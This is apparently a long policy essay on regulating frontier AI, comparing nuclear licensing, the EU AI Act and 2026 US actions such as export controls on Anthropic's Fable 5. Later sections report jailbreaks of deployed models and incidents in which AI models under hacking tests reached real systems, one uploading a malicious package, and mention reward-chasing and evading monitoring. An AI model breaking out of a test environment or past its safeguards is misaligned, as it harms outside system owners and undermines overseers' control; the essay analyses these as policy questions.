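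The main criticism of safety cases is that someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons to believe it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She thinks safety analysts should look for ways a system could be dangerous.

In 2006 a British military patrol plane, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the contractors and officials had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the safety case largely as paperwork and missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the plane.

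Others doubt that developers will have time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in January 2025 that if extremely capable systems arrive within a few years, companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high confidence, and that they would probably have to slow down a lot to do so.

These are good reasons not to accept a safety case on the developer's word. A regulator could pay a separate team to write the strongest case against release and require the developer to answer it. The regulator could also say in advance which findings would stop a release, so that the developer couldn't respond to every failed test by extending its argument.

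### Did licensing suppress nuclear power?

Critics say that the NRC made reactors so slow and expensive to license that America kept burning coal. In 1980 the NRC's advisers cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, roughly a large reactor's annual output. If that is right, blocking a safe reactor can cause deaths that the NRC's accident statistics don't include.

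Licensing can be expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of work preparing its first design for certification. Applicants also pay the NRC by the hour for its reviewers' time. The NRC's technical review of the NuScale design took about three and a half years, and the certification did not become final until 2023.

President Trump sided with the critics in Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development", according to the trade magazine POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The NRC must now decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within 12. If it misses a deadline, it can lose some of its fees (POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform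 Workload Intensify* (2026)). The order also told the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to consider economic and national-security benefits alongside safety.

In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that companies can choose to use. Probabilistic risk assessment is central to these rules, whereas it mostly supplements the older ones (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Part 53 also drops a proposed requirement for plants to have a programme to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". In July the NRC proposed a further 553 pages of changes, and its chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027 (POWER, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). New deadlines for legal challenges apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026 (National Law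 Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

This speed may reduce the NRC's ability to check applicants' calculations. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows" (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). The White House has proposed cutting almost 200 more jobs. Risk assessments depend on many assumptions, so a regulator that uses them more needs more experts.

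Supporters of licensing reply that it was only one reason for the shortage of new reactors. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licence in 2012, four years after the application, but construction then took more than a decade and cost over twice the original estimate. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers caused more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of a later increase in the cost of containment buildings. This evidence suggests that faster licensing alone would not have produced hundreds of cheap reactors. The NRC may still be partly responsible for the indirect costs, since regulation can add to them, for example when workers have to wait for inspections.

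Accidents can also suppress a technology. In its 1986 policy, the NRC warned that severe core damage could destroy public confidence even if it harmed nobody outside the plant. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors, and most of those not destroyed in the accident stayed closed for years.

An AI regulator could reduce the danger of excessive delay by licensing only the few most capable models and by publishing an estimate of the benefits the public lost to each delay. It could also set deadlines like the EPA's for new chemicals. If the regulator missed a deadline, it would forfeit its fee, but the developer still couldn't sell the model without a license.

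## The EU AI Act: a product-safety law extended to general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Most of it regulates AI systems as products, based on the purpose their makers state. Legislators added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with duties that cover harm to society as a whole. Under that chapter, developers don't need a licence to release a model, but a European regulator can demand evidence from them and order the model off the market.

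### Toys, lifts and hiring software

In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed regulating AI much as Europe regulates toys, lifts and machinery. Under this approach, the law sets broad safety requirements and standards organisations work out the technical details. If a company follows an official "harmonised standard", authorities presume that its product meets the corresponding requirement. Before selling the product, the company must check that it complies with the law, a step called a conformity assessment. For some riskier products, an independent body must be involved in the check. National market surveillance authorities then look for unsafe products on sale and can order recalls.

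The Act sorts AI systems mainly by intended purpose. It bans a few uses, such as most software that reads employees' emotions at work. Systems for high-risk uses, such as border control, have to meet safety requirements, and chatbots have to tell people that they are machines. The Act doesn't regulate the rest. According to European Commission guidance, the Commission estimated while preparing its proposal that 85% of AI systems would be in this last group.

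Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, because employment is on the Act's list of sensitive areas. Its maker will have to manage the risks, check the quality of the data, keep logs and make sure people can oversee the software. For hiring tools, the maker does the conformity assessment itself. A substantial change to the software can require a new assessment.

This method does not work for a general-purpose model, because its developer could truthfully say that it was not intended for any high-risk use. If another company built a hiring tool on the model, the 2021 proposal would have placed most of the duties on that company, even though it had never seen the training data and could not fix the model.

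ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and made the gap in the draft's coverage of general-purpose models hard to ignore. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for model developers, while France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 put duties in the law but let companies use a voluntary code to show compliance.

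| | High-risk AI systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What brings them under the rules | Intended use | Capability, presumed above 10^25 training operations |
| Check before release | Conformity assessment, usually by the maker | The developer's own risk assessment |
| Where the details are | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
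| Enforcement begins | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2026 |

### Duties for the most capable models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the European market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

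*Recital 110* of the AI Act includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. This is much broader than the usual test for a medicine or a toaster, because the people harmed don't have to be users and the regulator doesn't have to identify individual victims.

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

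A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The company can argue that the model is not among the most capable. The duties stop if the Commission agrees; otherwise they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

These companies must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft. These duties apply to open-weight models too. The Act gives less attention to environmental harm. It requires developers to document a model's energy consumption but doesn't limit it.

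Someone who modifies a model usually takes on none of these duties. The Commission considers a modifier the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, as the $200 experiment on Meta's model showed. The threshold spares thousands of small businesses unnecessary paperwork, but it uses computing power as a proxy for how much a change matters, which is plainly wrong when the change removes safeguards.

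The Act also has a gap for models that companies keep for themselves. Its duties apply to models placed on the European market, and the European Commission counts internal use as placement on the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that plans to sell a model must consider risks that arise during its development. But a prototype used only for research may be outside the law until the company decides to sell it, and one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was a prototype.

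### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how to test for systemic risk or how much risk is too much. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

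A company that follows the safety chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks its model poses. It decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model, and sends the AI Office a report, similar to a safety case, explaining why the risk is acceptable.

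The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. As with Anthropic's pilot reports, the developer judges whether its model's risk is acceptable, though a regulator can now question that judgment. Carpenter and Ezell would expect weaker testing when the regulator cannot veto a release. The AI Office's power to act after release should reduce that problem but probably won't remove it.

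Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the law and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Companies that don't sign can also expect more requests for information.

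Following the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a package of amendments to the Act, notes that codes do not create a presumption of conformity. That seems sensible while testing methods are immature, because a company can't defend a dangerous model simply by showing that it followed an outdated procedure.

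Under the code, a company must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. OpenAI may have thought it had no duty to report, or it may have sent a confidential report that Benifei did not know about. Either way, the episode is a reason to say clearly whether the deadline applies to unreleased models.

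### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so one regulator covers model developers across the EU. It got its enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that increase in severity. The office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, or if its scientific panel issues an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require safeguards, restrict the model, or order its withdrawal or recall. It can also accept a company's promises and make them legally binding.

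The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to a developer that ignores a request for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

These powers do little about open weights that people have already downloaded. Even if the AI Office takes a model off the European market, an agent running in another country can still break into a European hospital's computers.

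The office took its first formal step in late August 2026, when it sent out requests for information. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. Mondaq says the recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models, though the Commission has not named them. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties.

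Starting with questions is reasonable for a new regulator that needs to find out what the companies are doing, but it is weak evidence about whether the office would withdraw a popular model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

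Staffing could limit this work. The whole office had about 125 staff in 2025, and many of them fund research or encourage businesses to adopt AI. Christoph describes the unit that supervises systemic-risk models as small, and cites the research group Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about a third of the current staff of America's Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees far more companies. Hiring people who can find flaws in a frontier developer's tests will probably be harder than getting the budget to pay them.

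The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, which the Commission appointed in June (the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The Commission also opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). Whistleblowers could be especially useful because the office doesn't station inspectors at AI developers the way the NRC does at nuclear plants.

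The office is also exposed to political pressure. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading developers are American, so a large AI fine could start a trade dispute. The officials who would impose it work for the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements.

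### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, mostly concerned the product-safety part of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The rules were postponed because harmonised standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities they needed. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact.

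The delay is hard to avoid if companies have no standards to follow, but it could let more high-risk systems avoid the rules. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. As with cigarettes in America, the older product would face lighter rules than a safer new one.

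The amendments also moved machinery mostly out of the AI Act and back under its own safety law, to avoid duplication. But they expanded the AI Office's job, which now includes supervising AI systems made by the same corporate group as the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If any of these systems needs an outside conformity assessment, the Commission will be responsible for that check before the system is sold. This is a form of pre-market review, but it applies to certain uses and not to the frontier models themselves.

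One amendment departs from the idea of intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers both systems built for this and any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. In January 2026, before the ban, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, Europe's law on online platforms, to investigate X over sexualised images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

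The maker of a general image generator therefore can't escape the ban by saying it intended the system for other uses. Legislators could use the same wording for other dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. It would be harder to apply to cyberattacks because the same code may serve an attacker or a defender, whereas an inspector can recognise a forbidden image.

### Is computing power a good threshold?

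Training a language model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would take 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. The same model trained on 17 trillion fragments would be just above the threshold, though the two would probably be about equally dangerous.

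A regulator can still use a computing-power threshold to decide whom to question first. Developers know how much computing power they are using before training is finished, but they don't know the results of any test of the model's abilities that early. Computing power is also expensive, so they are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. The Act lets companies contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. Because the threshold isn't final, Wang and Barocas's objection that computing power is a poor guide to most harms is much less damaging.

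The number goes out of date as training methods improve. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, many of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The figure includes post-training as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on that post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

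A threshold of 10^26 operations, which some American laws and bills use, would therefore miss many models from a leading developer. Europe's threshold of 10^25 probably still covers most of them, but may not as training methods improve. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train in 2026, and better methods cut the amount needed for the same abilities by two-thirds every year (both numbers are invented). An equally capable model would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 2027 and 5.6 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below the European threshold.

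The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but the Act gives it two conflicting aims. Singling out the "most advanced" models would mean raising the threshold as developers spend more on training, while continuing to cover models with a particular dangerous ability would mean lowering it as training becomes more efficient. A model that could help someone make a virus in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2028, when it is far from the most advanced. A law meant to address danger should therefore also have a fixed list of abilities that bring a model under its rules.

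OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. He proposed that companies agree on limits and not go past each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit because it leaves out everything a model learns in later training.

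The figures IT之家 reports for four older OpenAI models show the problem. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. A lower loss means better prediction.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was more capable. It would also have encouraged developers to put more effort into later training. Kaplan warned that flaws in that training can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Europe's count of operations at least includes later training.

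Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. Developers would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Kaplan's employer would be subject to any limit, which is a reason for some caution, but the waiting period would cover a stage that the Act mostly leaves to the developer.

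Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether one improvement was twice as large as another. That matters less for a legal threshold, which only has to put models on the right side of a line. But the choice of tests still affects how models rank, and a company could make its model look weaker by not trying hard to bring out its abilities.

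The most practical solution is probably to keep a low computing threshold for notification and use tests of specific abilities to decide which models face the full rules. The Act already allows much of this, since it bases classification on capabilities and lets the Commission add benchmarks.

### Rights, society and product standards

Legal scholars objected to the product-safety approach from the start. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable must hold. But if a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women, a technical committee has no special authority to decide whether that gap is acceptable, because the question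 is political and legal.

Nathalie Smuha objected on different grounds in *Beyond the Individual* (2021), arguing that some uses of AI damage interests that belong to everyone, such as fair elections or trust in the courts, even when the harm to each person is too small to complain about. Smuha thought legislators should borrow from environmental law, for example by monitoring effects on society over time and giving the public rights to information and a say in decisions. A conformity assessment does little of this. It would also miss the problem that arises when several employers use hiring tools that share one model's mistakes.

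The added chapter addresses part of this criticism. Its definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole, its rules apply regardless of a model's intended purpose, and a public authority enforces them.

However, the risk has to be specific to the most capable models, so the rules may not cover harms that less capable models could cause just as easily, such as teenagers' dependence on companion chatbots. The code names only four dangers that companies must always study, and manipulation is the only one that resembles the gradual changes in belief that worry Kolt. Whether a company studies discrimination or damage to democracy depends largely on whether it identifies that risk as systemic. Most of the evidence also comes from tests on the model, which can measure whether it is persuasive but not whether a country's voters are becoming easier to mislead.

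The Digital Services Act may be a better tool for some of those harms. It places special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever technology they use. These companies must assess their effects on public debate, elections, minors and mental health every year, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Under the 2026 amendments, AI built into such a service goes through that assessment first. An audience threshold suits harms that depend mainly on how many people use a product, though it is a poor way to find a dangerous prototype.

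## The United States in 2026: voluntary testing and export controls

In the spring of 2026, no American agency had powers like those of Europe's AI Office. None had the authority to review a model before release, and nobody had tried to force one off the market. By the end of June, the Trump administration had talked about approving models the way drugs are approved, said in an executive order that it was not requiring licenses, and used export law in a way that took two models offline.

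### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April but gave it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at hacking. The company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser" (Reuters, *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say*, 2026). That week the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the model. All the banks were large enough that their failure could endanger the financial system (Semafor, *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears*, 2026). The White House chief of staff then arranged to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

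The officials could warn the banks, but the decision to hold the model back was Anthropic's. A less cautious company could have put the same model on sale.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which new models would be released once they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Taken literally, that would have been approval regulation and would have required tests that do not yet exist.

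The idea lasted about two weeks. President Trump objected even to the voluntary scheme that officials drafted, and cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he would not put that at risk, PBS reported. The draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and industry leaders had objected that this would slow them down. The final version allowed 30 days.

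### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The process measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological virus.

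Developers can ask whether a model is covered and can give the government access to it. The text sets this access at up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. These would be organisations such as power companies that could use the model to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers had it. News reports usually give a later deadline, describing the access as lasting up to 30 days before public release.

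The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House added in a social media post that it was not conducting any oversight of AI models, because that would chill free speech and innovation (King & Spalding, a law firm). But the order's final section leaves agencies' existing legal authority unchanged, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

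### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access either version. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable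 way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both versions down for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should prevent. This jailbreak essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

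Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the letter removed an ability that anyone could still get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but the government has not published any that contradict them.

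Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. No developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. This is a convincing objection to the standard, but a less convincing one to acting quickly, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. If the safeguards had failed more broadly, Fable 5's users would have had Mythos-level help with hacking, and the government could not rule this out on a Friday afternoon. A model that runs on its developer's computers is also easy to switch back on, so a false alarm does less damage than it would at a car factory.

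Even so, officials could have asked for a fix first. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether officials had done so and what evidence would be enough to restore access (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked him to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily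 strong. If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, it is unclear why the letter was necessary.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

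Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether either power covers what happened. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees its answer but not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to enough questions. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat showing that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

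The department's past advice also weakens its case. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members think it doesn't have that power now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

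Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. When asked whether his bureau had analysed the risk itself, he said that was CAISI's job (S&P Global (2026)). So CAISI was responsible for the technical judgement and the bureau for the legal one, and neither published its reasons.

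Kessler also said companies would cooperate with a voluntary scheme because they now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Since he can cut off a developer's foreign customers, developers who hear this from him will probably not regard testing as optional.

### The suspicion of retaliation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government because it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American firm. The digital-rights group EFF says a court has temporarily blocked those sanctions. It calls them unconstitutional retaliation and sees the export controls as a continuation of that retaliation. The R Street Institute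 similarly points out that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the government did nothing about that model.

Some evidence weighs against the view that the White House was punishing Anthropic. The report came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic with no obvious reason to help punish the company. The controls ended within three weeks, after a technical fix. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI also had to hold back its best model, though at officials' request rather than under an order like the one Anthropic received.

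Lutnick's motive is unclear from the public record. Published criteria would have made it much easier to judge, because outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 met them and GPT-5.5 did not. Without such criteria, even an honest official has no way to show that a decision was about the model and not the company.

A formal approval would have given Anthropic some protection too. Before the launch, it tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and a person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release. That approval had no legal status, so the government could reverse it in three days. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, must hold a hearing before it orders a recall.

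The letter also affected people outside the dispute. Some foreign governments began to doubt they could depend on American AI, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A Canadian hospital that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model over a weekend.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an ordinary launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited the initial release on 26 June to a small group of customers. OpenAI passed their names to officials, who gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The company called the limited release a short-term step and objected to making it the default because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others (OpenAI's *Previewing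 GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026)).

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company permission to go ahead (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense, since the request had no legal force but OpenAI still waited almost two weeks.

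Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which dislikes all approval regulation, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. That criticism should also worry supporters of approval regulation, because a developer facing an unstated standard has little idea which experiments to run.

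The June order was supposed to fix this. Officials finished the testing framework by the beginning of August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). They discussed the framework with the industry but did not publish it, and it was still confidential in mid-September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model and found the process "productive". Neither side has to release the results of a review or confirm that one took place.

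Keeping some of this secret is reasonable, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners or to what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government publish criteria for the partners and leave the tests classified.

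Anthropic is drafting an industry standard with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It would score jailbreaks on four questions: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. Because existing tools keep improving, that question needs a fixed baseline, as would a review of open-weight models.

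### Break-ins during testing

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was one of several that summer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, described four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed signs that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to hide their actions. British government testers reported a further case. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models, according to CNN in August and the Indian Express in September.

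These incidents show a problem with the June order that a longer review period would not solve. The NSA's threshold depends on how well a model hacks, which has to be measured with hacking tests. The break-ins happened during such tests, so a review that begins once a model has crossed the threshold comes too late to prevent such break-ins.

Preventing such escapes requires rules about the tests. A regulator could require developers to disconnect the test machines from the internet, have someone outside the project confirm the isolation, and report any escape within a day. These rules would resemble the salmon approval, which covered the tanks as well as the fish. They would also apply to government testers, who use the same models and can make the same configuration mistakes.

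### The task force

In October the White House set up an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The heads of large technology companies had earlier met and signed what Trump called a "morally binding" agreement to monitor the safety of their systems and accept outside reviews (Yeni Şafak, *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, citing the Wall Street Journal). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

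Clayton has 120 days to recommend what federal oversight should look like, so the advice is due in early 2027. The task force will also review how companies report hacks and jailbreaks to the government. Clayton thinks existing law covers most of the harms, and the task force is starting from voluntary standards. Members of Congress have already drafted their own bills.

### Two institutes that test models

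CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025 and shifted its mission toward innovation (Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). It tests models under agreements with developers and cannot block a release. IFP, a think tank, put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, part of it a loan, and estimated that even a minimal version of the office would need $26 million a year. Rep. Jay Obernolte said the Hugging Face break-in showed how urgent CAISI's work was. He had earlier proposed raising its funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody knew how much the office would need, according to FedScoop.

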